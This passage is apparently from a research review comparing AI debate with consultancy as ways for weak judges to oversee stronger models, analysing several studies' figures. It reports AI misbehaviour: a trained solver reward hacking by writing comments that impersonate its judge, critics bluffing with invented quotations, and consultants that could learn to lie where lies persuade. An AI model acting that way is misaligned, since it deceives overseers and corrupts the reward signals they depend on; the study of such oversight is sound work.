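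In the paper's example from the logic puzzles, the critic also endorsed a wrong answer. It had considered a sound objection and dropped it, but the judge revived it. A judge may therefore benefit from a critic's reasoning even when the critic's conclusion is wrong. Judges usually reached the critic's verdict, so neither case is typical.

### Can the critic's ability predict when debate will help?

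The researchers propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. Since they always occurred together, the experiments can't show whether one alone would be enough.

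Another plausible measure, whether the advisor model is better at recognising a correct solution than at producing one, didn't distinguish the pairings because all the advisors were. Their accuracy was 60% to 74% when solving problems and 76% to 91% when checking solutions. A critic that is good at checking may therefore still not help a judge that is equally good at it. In the gpt-oss pairing, the researchers describe the critic as only slightly worse than the judge, but the published counts suggest it was about six points worse.

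With only five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate's success would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The researchers considered several measures, which makes a chance fit more likely, and they acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Both logic pairings benefited from debate but only one of the three code pairings did, so the type of task could also explain some of the pattern.

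The link between the critic's lead and debate's advantage is also partly arithmetic. If the judge adopts the critic's verdict in debate and relies on its own ability in consultancy, then:

debate score − consultancy score ≈ critic's score − judge's score alone

The rerun roughly follows this pattern. As the prompt and judge changed, in the order of the table's columns, the critic's lead over the judge was about 19, 11, 6 and 7 points, and debate's advantage was 14.0, 7.3, 3.3 and 1.9. These four results use the same transcripts, so they aren't independent confirmations. None of the five pairings tested the less obvious part of the proposal, that some judges fail to use a better critic, because the two judges that seldom checked had critics no better than themselves.

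The comparison is still useful before running debates. Someone could test the critic and the judge separately on a small set of problems with known answers. If the judge alone does as well as the critic, a critic of that quality probably won't add much.

### Do votes, examples or written reasoning change the gap?

Experimenters can also keep the same model and change how it reaches its verdict. Majority voting has the clearest effect on the gap. When Khan and colleagues tried it with GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose by four points in debate but didn't improve in consultancy. Three votes were enough to get the full gain.

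If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were correct 57.6% of the time after debate and 48.8% after consultancy. If groups of three had decided by majority vote and each judge's errors were independent, accuracy would have been about 61% and 48%, widening the gap from 9 points to 13. The actual effect would probably be smaller because people reading similar arguments tend to make similar mistakes.

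The study tried voting in debate but not in consultancy. Groups of people were right 62.5% of the time by simple majority and 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence, which was the most accurate method the study tried with people. But individual judges in the same pool were already right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement over their pre-debate opinions came from the debate itself. Voting helped models even less. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with an assigned belief about the topic, went from 50.5% accuracy before debate to 53.8% after it, which wasn't a significant gain. Panels of seven did no better.

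Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt has had mixed effects. When Khan and colleagues added two to four past debates with their correct verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about six points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges six examples and found no significant improvement overall.

Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates of Michael and colleagues. The model improved when it learned to give only the correct answer, but got worse when it learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Both this training and the worked examples used only debates, which could widen the gap between debate and consultancy for reasons unrelated to the merits of debate. A fair comparison would give the judge equal numbers of debate and consultancy examples.

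Kenton and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step before answering, a common way to improve a model's accuracy, either made no significant difference or did harm. They suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem itself may disregard better reasoning from the advisors. The judge that invented bugs in correct programs made a similar mistake. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, did too little checking of its own and missed a valid objection.

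Instructions to reason independently can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the judge's own reasoning is reliable. They could also narrow the gap between debate and consultancy without improving either, because a judge that ignores the advisors and relies on its own reasoning will score the same in both.

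## Does a stronger judge widen the gap or close it?

Stronger judges have widened debate's advantage over consultancy in some published experiments and narrowed it in others. When Khan and colleagues gave three model judges the same transcripts about stories the judges couldn't read, the more capable judges did clearly better in debate but barely better in consultancy, so debate's advantage grew. When Elasky and colleagues gave a larger judge the same transcripts about programming problems, most of debate's advantage disappeared. The most likely reason for the difference is that a capable judge can check a program for itself but can't work out what happens in a story it has never seen. This explains most but not all of the evidence, because advisors can also talk a capable judge out of a right answer.

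### How much of the missing accuracy does each format recover?

Stronger judges usually score higher even without advisors, so raw accuracy doesn't show how much the advisors contributed. Khan and colleagues therefore also report the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from earlier work on weak models supervising strong ones:

PGR = (accuracy with the format − accuracy of direct answering) ÷ (accuracy with the full text − accuracy of direct answering)

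GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 48% when it answered alone and 92.5% when it could read the story, a difference of 44.5 points. Debate raised its accuracy to 75.6%, recovering 27.6 of those points, or 62%. Consultancy raised it to 54%, recovering about 13%.

Across the three judges (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo), debate's lead in PGR grew with the judge's ability, while consultancy's PGR fell. That fall could happen even if consultancy helped stronger judges just as much as weaker ones. For example, two judges might both score 48% alone and 54% with a consultant, but 78% and 92.5% respectively after reading the story. Consultancy adds six points for each, but its PGR is 20% for the weaker judge and 13% for the stronger one. It is safer to conclude that accuracy with consultancy hardly rose as judges improved.

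Better model judges widened debate's advantage, but human judges narrowed it on the same kind of task. People were better judges than GPT-4-Turbo in both formats, but their debate advantage was 10 points, compared with 22 for the model. Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had read the story, but they expected such readers to score at least 89%. If the true figure lies between 89% and 100%, debate recovered 70% to 97% of the gap for human judges and consultancy recovered 45% to 62%. Human judges were much better than GPT-4-Turbo at telling right consultants from wrong ones, a skill that had apparently improved little from one model to the next.

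### Two reasons the trend may look too steep

All three model judges read the same transcripts, but GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, had also chosen the most persuasive of the advisors' sixteen drafts, so the arguments were selected to persuade it in particular. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged debates less accurately when a different model, GPT-4-Base, chose the drafts. In consultancy, more persuasive drafts made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate. Using GPT-4-Turbo both to choose drafts and to judge may therefore have raised its debate score and lowered its consultancy score, which would widen the gap for the strongest judge in particular.

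The main comparison used three rounds, which may also have lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its accuracy fell significantly when debates ran beyond two rounds, whereas GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. Shorter debates would probably have raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's debate score, and with it debate's advantage for that judge.

Neither point is likely to reverse the trend. In a separate set of debates between advisors of different abilities, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges whichever model was debating. It also separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply, which suggests it was better at comparing arguments.

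### Can ability replace evidence the judge never sees?

A simple model shows how the same improvement in a judge can widen the gap on one task and close it on another. Let s be the share of questions that the judge can settle without help. On the remaining questions, let δ be its accuracy in debate and κ its accuracy in consultancy. If the judge always keeps an answer it has worked out for itself, then:

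D − C = (1 − s)(δ − κ)

A more capable judge compares arguments better, which raises δ. The judge improves less in consultancy because the consultant can still leave out the decisive evidence. When the source is hidden, s stays near zero however capable the judge is, so the gap grows. When the judge can see the whole source, s rises too, so the advisors matter on fewer questions. The numbers below are hypothetical.

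| Task | Judge | s | δ | κ | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Weaker | 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 10 points |
| Hidden information | Stronger | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 25 points |
| Visible information | Weaker | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 7 points |
| Visible information | Stronger | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.5 points |

A judge with no ability would guess in both formats, so there would be no gap. On visible-information tasks, the gap should therefore grow at first as judges improve and then shrink. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* similarly assumes that a judge with no ability chooses at random between two disagreeing experts. In its experiments on expert-level questions, judges averaged 49.2% accuracy with standard debate.

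The results of Kenton and colleagues fit this pattern for both their weakest and strongest judges. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did no better with debate than when answering directly, whether the text was hidden or everything was visible. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did better with debate than alone when the text was hidden but worse when everything was visible. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments and that, on visible-information tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro had no weakness that the debaters could offset. They consider the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the most informative about supervising a stronger system.

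They also varied the debaters while keeping Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On hidden-information tasks, stronger debaters won more often and made the judge more accurate, but on visible-information tasks, the choice of debater mattered much less. We would expect this if the judge relied on the debaters for facts when information was hidden and on its own reasoning when it was visible.

But the model can't explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone. If judges always kept the answers they could work out, debate could lower their accuracy only if they did worse than guessing on the rest. The debaters must have talked this judge out of some right answers. A consultant can do the same, so a gap may remain even when the judge could have answered correctly alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge on the image task, where it scored lower with consultancy than with debate or direct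 answering. The paper is inconsistent about whether debate's lead over consultancy was significant.

The comparison between stories and programs has other weaknesses. In the story experiments, the consultant was assigned an answer to defend, while in the code experiments the proposer defended its own solution. The models, scoring and instructions differed too. A cleaner test would use the same judges and the same QuALITY questions, once with the story hidden and once with it visible. GPT-4-Turbo scores 92.5% when it can read the story, so debate could add at most 7.5 points to that. A larger gap between debate and consultancy would mean that the consultant had made the judge less accurate than reading alone.

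Whether debate helps also depends on how the critic's ability compares with the judge's. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the three pairings in which debate helped were also the most capable ones tested. The critic in those pairings was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a capable judge could benefit from debate.

### Do people gain from debate when models don't?

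Carro and colleagues had people and models judge the same kind of debate, with no hidden text. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each question offered one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or the consultant, for three rounds of up to 100 words per turn.

The researchers recruited human judges online, all English speakers without specialist knowledge, and told them not to look anything up. Each judge chose a statement, rated their confidence, took part in one debate or consultancy, and then answered again. Accuracy rose to 57.6% among the 92 judges who read a debate (p = 0.028) but fell slightly, to 48.8%, among the 80 who questioned a consultant.

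The nine-point gap in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly eight points, so chance could explain it. The 19-point gap in improvement has a standard error of about nine, which makes it only just significant. The two groups also started with different beliefs. Before seeing the question, each judge had said whether a broader claim about the topic was true, and 49% of the debate judges got it wrong, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges. If both groups had contained equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs, the final gap would have been about 11 points.

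Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, close to the score of people who answered the debated question. Perhaps the debate changed their broader view of the topic, though their score wasn't significantly better than guessing.

Model judges began with far more knowledge. The table shows their accuracy without any assigned belief.

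| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | +6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% | −12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | −25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% | −10 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The three small models at the bottom lost accuracy mainly when the correct argument came second, because they favoured whichever argument came first.

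Carro and colleagues offer two explanations, and the one that fits better is that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Although no text was hidden, people didn't know the facts and couldn't look them up, so their task was much like a hidden-information task without verified quotes. The larger models were mostly being tested on what they already knew. The other explanation, which the researchers suggest tentatively, is that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small models too far below it. But people gained even though they presumably knew least, and GPT-5.2 gained even though it started about as high as Claude Sonnet 4.

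The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models don't. The difference looks smaller when you count how often each judge abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

| Judge | Format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| People | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
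| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

People and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers in debate at almost the same rate. Claude corrected wrong answers less often, but it also had far fewer to correct. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their minds at the rates in the table, debate would have lowered that to about 81%. Much of the difference between people and Claude therefore comes from how much they knew at the start. This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same for better-informed people, who might well be harder to persuade.

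People and Claude differed more in how they responded to a lone consultant. People changed their answers over 40% of the time, whether they had been right or wrong. Claude changed about 14% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 54% after consultancy, and debate's advantage would have been about 27 points. With Claude as the judge, debate's advantage was 2.4 points. Claude was the only model judge in the consultancy experiments, so the study can't show how debate's advantage varies between models.

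### A weaker judge may need another rebuttal

If a weak judge depends more on the debaters, it should also benefit more from hearing them answer each other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* while training the debaters. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's approval replaces a person's as the reward. Reward hacking here means learning to win that approval without solving the task.

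The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and solved only about two thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, the judge read a proposed solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. Debate added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A longer version also let the solver reply to the critic. The reward was the average of eight independent verdicts.

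With the ordinary judge, the baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then declined as the solver learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge. Debate peaked at 74.7% and held its level for longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal brought no further benefit.

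The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They measured how well its verdicts matched the true results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Agreement held up best with the critic and rebuttal, less well with the critic alone, and worst in the baseline. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the ordinary judge with the critic alone.

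The transcripts suggest why. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. A judge needs the solver to point out such bluffs unless it can work through the problem and catch them itself. The solver's rebuttals were flawed too, with capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw them.

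This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who found that extra rounds hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo. But their debaters only followed instructions and often repeated quotes in later rounds, while the solver in the mathematics experiment was trained to write a rebuttal that would help it win. The solver also spoke last, which would help the judge whenever the solution was right. The benefit of another round therefore depends on how the debaters use it as well as on the judge.

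The experiment doesn't measure debate's advantage over consultancy. In its baseline, the solver chooses its own answer and there is no extended attempt to persuade the judge, so the baseline is closer to a one-turn open consultancy than to assigned consultancy. Limiting a model's reasoning may also have different effects from replacing it with a less capable model.

### Can weak models stand in for people?

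Researchers often use weak models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, then treat the results as a guide to how people would judge a much stronger system. The two studies with both kinds of judge suggest that no simple correction will convert results from model judges into results from human ones. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, replacing people with GPT-4-Turbo more than doubled debate's advantage. That model had no information about the stories and could barely tell right consultants from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, replacing people with Claude Sonnet 4, which could already answer most of the questions and was hard to persuade, reduced debate's advantage in final accuracy from about nine points to two.

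Models may also disagree with people about which arguments are good. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between two copies of a weaker model, either Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Model judges had rated Claude 2.1 as much more persuasive, by 139 points on a chess-style scale, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. In a separate experiment, human judges were clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo, which model judges had rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. The two experiments used different questions, which could explain part of the difference.

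Human and model judges also differ in their confidence. In the same study, human judges were underconfident in debate. In static debate, their verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every format, so its confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts to trust. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy even though their accuracy didn't improve, while Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less confident. An experiment with only the model would not have shown that a lone advisor can give people false confidence.

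Khan and colleagues found that pooling several people's verdicts raised accuracy in every format, including consultancy, by up to ten points. Pooling repeated votes from GPT-4-Turbo helped only in debate, probably because a single model tends to repeat its mistakes, while different people make different ones.

Some of these differences may shrink with training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debates are unfamiliar to models because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. They suggest training models specifically to judge debates. That could make the models better judges without making them judge more like people, so they wouldn't necessarily be better stand-ins for human judges.

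Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that a developer may well use an older model to judge its successor during training. The relevant measure is then debate's advantage with that model as judge, since the model isn't a proxy for a human judge. They caution that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a person supervising a much stronger system might fail in other ways.

General ability is a poor basis for choosing a judge model when the aim is to predict what people would do. A model would match people more closely if it answered about as many questions correctly without advisors as they do, and agreed about as often with consultants who are right and with consultants who are wrong. Experimenters could measure these three rates with human judges on a small set of questions before running thousands of sessions with a model.

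## Does the gap survive a fairer version of consultancy?

Much of debate's advantage disappears when consultancy is made fairer. In an experiment with trained advisors, adding a second consultant who argued for the opposite answer removed about seven points of debate's nine-point lead. When consultants argued for the answers they favoured, judges were often at least as accurate as with debate. But those judges mostly went along with the consultant, and they caught far fewer of its mistakes than debate judges did.

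### What the half-wrong baseline measures

A debate always includes the case for the right answer, while an assigned consultancy includes it only half the time. Judges could therefore do better with debate simply because they hear both sides, even if the debaters never engaged with each other. Kenton and colleagues accept that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that beating it is weak evidence of which format is best.

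Defenders of assigned consultancy usually argue that it models a worst case, in which an advisor is trained only to persuade judges who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) urged researchers to adopt a tougher baseline. One of the people behind the original consultancy experiments replied in the comments that assigned consultancy was meant to measure how much a judge learns from an advisor, not to be a practical way to answer questions. The commenter added that this learning is hard to measure if the judge can score well just by agreeing.

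A judge who knows that the advisor is right 90% of the time also has less left to learn. That judge starts with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a judge who starts at 50% on each of two answers, so differences between formats become harder to detect.

This is a good reason to use assigned consultancy when comparing how much the judge learns from each format. That comparison doesn't help someone decide whether to replace ordinary practice with debate, because an ordinary assistant usually gives its own best answer.

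### Could a consultant be trusted to pick its own answer?

In Roger's proposal, the consultant picks an answer and argues for it. The judge estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and that estimate becomes the consultant's reward in training. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer, and no judge is needed.

This might work even with a consultant inclined to deceive. If the best case for the right answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, the consultant gets more reward for telling the truth, though it must be able to identify the right answer.

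Roger argues that such a consultant could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the strength of an argument, as the judge sees it, varies randomly around +ε for right answers and −ε for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of σ in both cases. If the judge picks whichever side seems stronger, debate is right with probability:

Φ(√2 × ε/σ)

As before, Φ converts a position on a standard bell curve into the share of cases below it. If ε is a tenth of σ, debate is right only 56% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the random part does best by always arguing for the right answer, because right answers earn slightly more on average. It would then choose the right answer every time, even though the judge can barely tell good arguments from bad.

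The example assumes that hearing the two arguments together doesn't change how convincing each is. Khan, first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, rejected that assumption in the comments. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them. If the wrong argument is more convincing, open consultancy trains the consultant to give the wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy would still make it argue for the right answer half the time.

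Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but said that experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter. Existing results give him some support. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, human judges agreed with 88% of right consultants and 40% of wrong ones, so honest consultants did better on average. With the model judge used by Khan and colleagues, the difference between right and wrong consultants was only eight points. But these are averages, and a consultant that could recognise the questions on which a lie is more convincing would still gain by lying on those.

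Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy, with a consultant trained in this way, would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the QuALITY stories. The open consultancy experiments described below don't test that prediction. They let the consultant argue for its own answer but don't train it to persuade, and they score the judge's verdict instead of the consultant's choice.

### When agreeing with everything looks like good judgment

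Letting consultants choose their answer can change which judge looks better. The table compares a judge who always agrees with the consultant to a more careful one who agrees with 90% of right consultants (h) and 40% of wrong ones (d). Each judge's accuracy comes from the earlier formula, r × h + (1 − r)(1 − d), where r is how often the consultant is right.

| How often the consultant is right | Judge who always agrees | More careful judge |
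|---|---|---|
| 50% (assigned consultancy) | 50% | 75% |
| 71% | 71% | 81% |
| 84% | 84% | 85% |
| 88% | 88% | 86% |

Once consultants are right more than about 86% of the time, the judge who never checks anything scores higher. The percentages in the last three rows come from Kenton and colleagues, whose consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, favoured the correct answer on 71% of the image questions, 84% of the text questions where everything was visible, and 88% of the questions with a hidden source text.

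Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy by reusing existing sessions. They had run each consultancy once for each answer, so they kept the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant's model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they labelled the debater who defended the model's own answer as the protagonist. Open debate uses the same transcripts as ordinary debate, so its overall accuracy hardly changes, and any change in debate's advantage comes from the consultancy score.

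That change removed debate's lead in several comparisons. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

The ranking changed again when the researchers looked only at questions the advisor had got wrong. Judges rejected wrong answers much more often in open debate, where an opponent argued against them. The cost was that they also rejected somewhat more right answers. Suppose debate lowers accuracy by x points when the advisor is right and raises it by y points when the advisor is wrong. Debate has the higher overall score only if:

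(1 − r) × y > r × x

With an advisor that is right 88% of the time, y has to be more than seven times x. At 71%, it only has to be about two and a half times x. A format can therefore be much better at catching the advisor's mistakes and still have lower overall accuracy, because there are few mistakes to catch. Those few cases matter a great deal if the verdicts are used to train the advisor.

Judges were also fooled more often by consultants who had chosen the wrong answer themselves than by consultants assigned it at random. When the consultant was right, judges agreed about equally often in open and assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions their consultant got wrong were harder than average. If so, the value of d measured in assigned consultancy is too low to predict what happens in open consultancy.

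Roger questioned the results in an online discussion, which prompted Kenton and colleagues to look for errors. They found that their code had selected sessions by the judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy scored about as well as the consultant's model did alone, as they would if they agreed with the consultant nearly every time.

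Roger wasn't surprised that judges missed the consultant's mistakes. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and open consultancy can't correct a wrong belief. He most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible, then checks whether it starts defending answers because they are easier to argue for, even though it thinks they are false.

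Debate still beat open consultancy in three of the five pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In at least one of those three, the size of its lead depended partly on the judge's prompt.

This may be partly because those experiments scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge who always agrees. The critic could also agree with the proposer, whereas the opponent in open debate always had to object. A critic that doesn't object to correct solutions is less likely to persuade the judge to reject them.

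### Adding a consultant for the other side

Open consultancy makes the lone advisor more honest but still gives the judge only one side. Double consultancy gives the judge both sides, but the advisors don't interact. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael compared double consultancy with debate on 433 hard questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read.

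The researchers also addressed judges' excessive trust in consultants. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained to persuade. At that rate, no judge could score above 78% in assigned consultancy. They therefore trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. The trained judge agreed with the least skilled consultants 36% of the time and with the most skilled about half the time, so excessive trust can't explain the gap that remained.

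The advisors were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned from transcripts of earlier sessions, some by people and some by GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers then had debaters practise against copies of themselves and consultants practise alone. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two speeches and learned to favour the one that led to higher confidence from the judge. The judge's confidence was the only reward, so this stage didn't use the correct answers.

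Every session had two rounds. In debate, both sides wrote their opening speeches independently and then wrote a second speech after reading the other's first. The researchers compared this with three kinds of consultancy:

- In single consultancy, one consultant gave both speeches, arguing for the right answer half the time.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the two results.
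- In double consultancy, the judge read both consultants' speeches together and gave one verdict.

Averaging a judge's probabilities across two consultancies, one for each answer, can correct for a tendency to believe whichever consultant it hears. Suppose the right answer is A, and the judge gives A an 80% probability after hearing A's consultant but only 40% after hearing B's. If the two verdicts are scored separately, the judge is right once and wrong once. The average probability for A is (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%, so the combined verdict is right.

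The table shows average accuracy across stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the debate model, before training against itself, chose to defend the correct answer.

| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

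Hearing a case for each answer, even in separate sessions, accounted for about four points of debate's lead. Reading the two cases together added three more. Only the remaining two points could come from the debaters' replies to each other or from their training. One-round debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, were as accurate as two-round debates. So most of debate's usual lead on these stories seems to come from the judge hearing both sides, and little from rebuttal.

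Harder questions may be an exception. Double consultancy almost matched debate on the easier ones but trailed by 3.7 points on the harder ones. There were only about 147 harder questions, so chance could explain much of that difference.

Recchia and colleagues found that reading an argument for each answer helped online workers mainly when the model's own answer was wrong. However, the workers who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (the score measures the squared distance between a probability and the truth, so lower is better). Seeing both sides may have made them more willing to reject a wrong answer without making them better at judging how sure to be.

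### Does an opponent matter more during training?

Making the advisors answer each other raised judge accuracy by only two points on average, but that average probably understates debate's lead over double consultancy at the end of training. Judges were about four points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). Judge accuracy did not improve in any of the three kinds of consultancy as the consultants became more persuasive.

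Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start of self-play. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. A judge who sees only one side may not notice how little evidence the consultant provides.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested whether the same advisors would persuade GPT-4o, which had received no training as a judge. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they learned worked only on the judge they trained with.

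These results leave open whether advisors need to rebut an opponent or only to compete with one. The consultants in the double format had trained only to win single consultancies, so the judge had never seen a competing argument when rewarding them. Researchers could test whether competition is enough by training consultants in double consultancy itself, rewarding each for beating an argument it never sees. If accuracy then rose as it did in debate, rebuttal would not be needed for the improvement.

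However, when the researchers trained consultants to give only one speech, judges did become more accurate as the consultants improved. The lack of progress in longer consultancies may therefore be related to the second speech, which mostly repeated the first.

### Why a second consultant didn't help with code

Elasky and colleagues also tried double consultancy, on programming problems, and found no reliable benefit. With the larger pair of Qwen models, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Debate scored about 83 with the same models. With the smaller pair, debate had no advantage over single consultancy, and adding a second consultant lowered the score from 69.4 to 63.8 (p = 0.003).

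The two studies use the same name for different formats. In the story experiment, the consultants had to defend opposite answers, so exactly one was right and the judge could choose by comparing their evidence. In the code experiment, each consultant wrote and defended its own program. Both programs could be correct or both wrong, and the judge decided on each one separately.

If the larger advisor solves 74% of the problems and its two attempts succeed or fail independently, one program is right and the other wrong in only about 38% of cases. The true share is probably lower, since copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems. A difference between the programs also doesn't prove that either is wrong, because a problem can have many correct solutions.

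A second consultant therefore gave the judge another program and another defence, but nobody examined the first program for mistakes. In the story experiment, arguing for one answer also challenged the other to a large extent, because a quotation supporting one usually counted against the other, whereas with code someone has to look for the mistakes. The result is useful mainly as a check on computing effort, since it shows that running a second advisor doesn't explain debate's gain on these problems.

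The single-consultancy score of 69.5 is close to the larger Qwen pair's score with the original judge prompt and about eight points below its score with the simpler prompt. A second consultant might have a different effect with the simpler prompt. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and didn't try it on the logic puzzles.

A closer equivalent of the story experiment would give the judge one program and two independent consultants, one arguing that the program works and the other that it fails. The version of debate in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening statement is close to this, and it did as well as the full debate.

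### Scoring a format by how well honesty pays

Changing how often the consultant is wrong can make consultancy fairer, but it is unclear which rate is fair. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid this question by measuring how much an advisor gains from arguing for the truth. To show why this measure is needed, they describe an imaginary format called OpenTrust, in which an advisor picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would have excellent accuracy even though it involves no oversight.

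Their alternative is the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p₁) − log(p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives the right answer after an advisor argues for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after an advisor argues for that one. These come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to one. If the judge believes an honest advisor with 80% probability and a lying one with 60%, the score is about 0.29. In OpenTrust, both probabilities are 100% and the score is zero.

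The researchers conclude that earlier studies used the wrong measure when they compared debate with consultancy by accuracy, but whether that is right depends on how the advisor is rewarded. Suppose the advisor earns one point when the judge picks its answer and nothing otherwise. In consultancy, being honest rather than dishonest then earns it h − d more points on average, which equals 2C − 1, where C is accuracy in assigned consultancy. In debate, the honest side wins with probability D and the dishonest side with probability 1 − D, so honesty gains 2D − 1. With this reward, comparing the two accuracies therefore gives the same ranking as comparing how much honesty gains. This is a reason to assign the advisor the wrong answer half the time, regardless of how often real advisors are wrong.

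A logarithmic reward can change the ranking. A judge who assigns 90% probability to an honest advisor's answer and 40% to a liar's has an ASD of 0.81. A more suspicious judge who assigns 70% and 20% has an ASD of 1.25, even though the difference is 50 percentage points in both cases.

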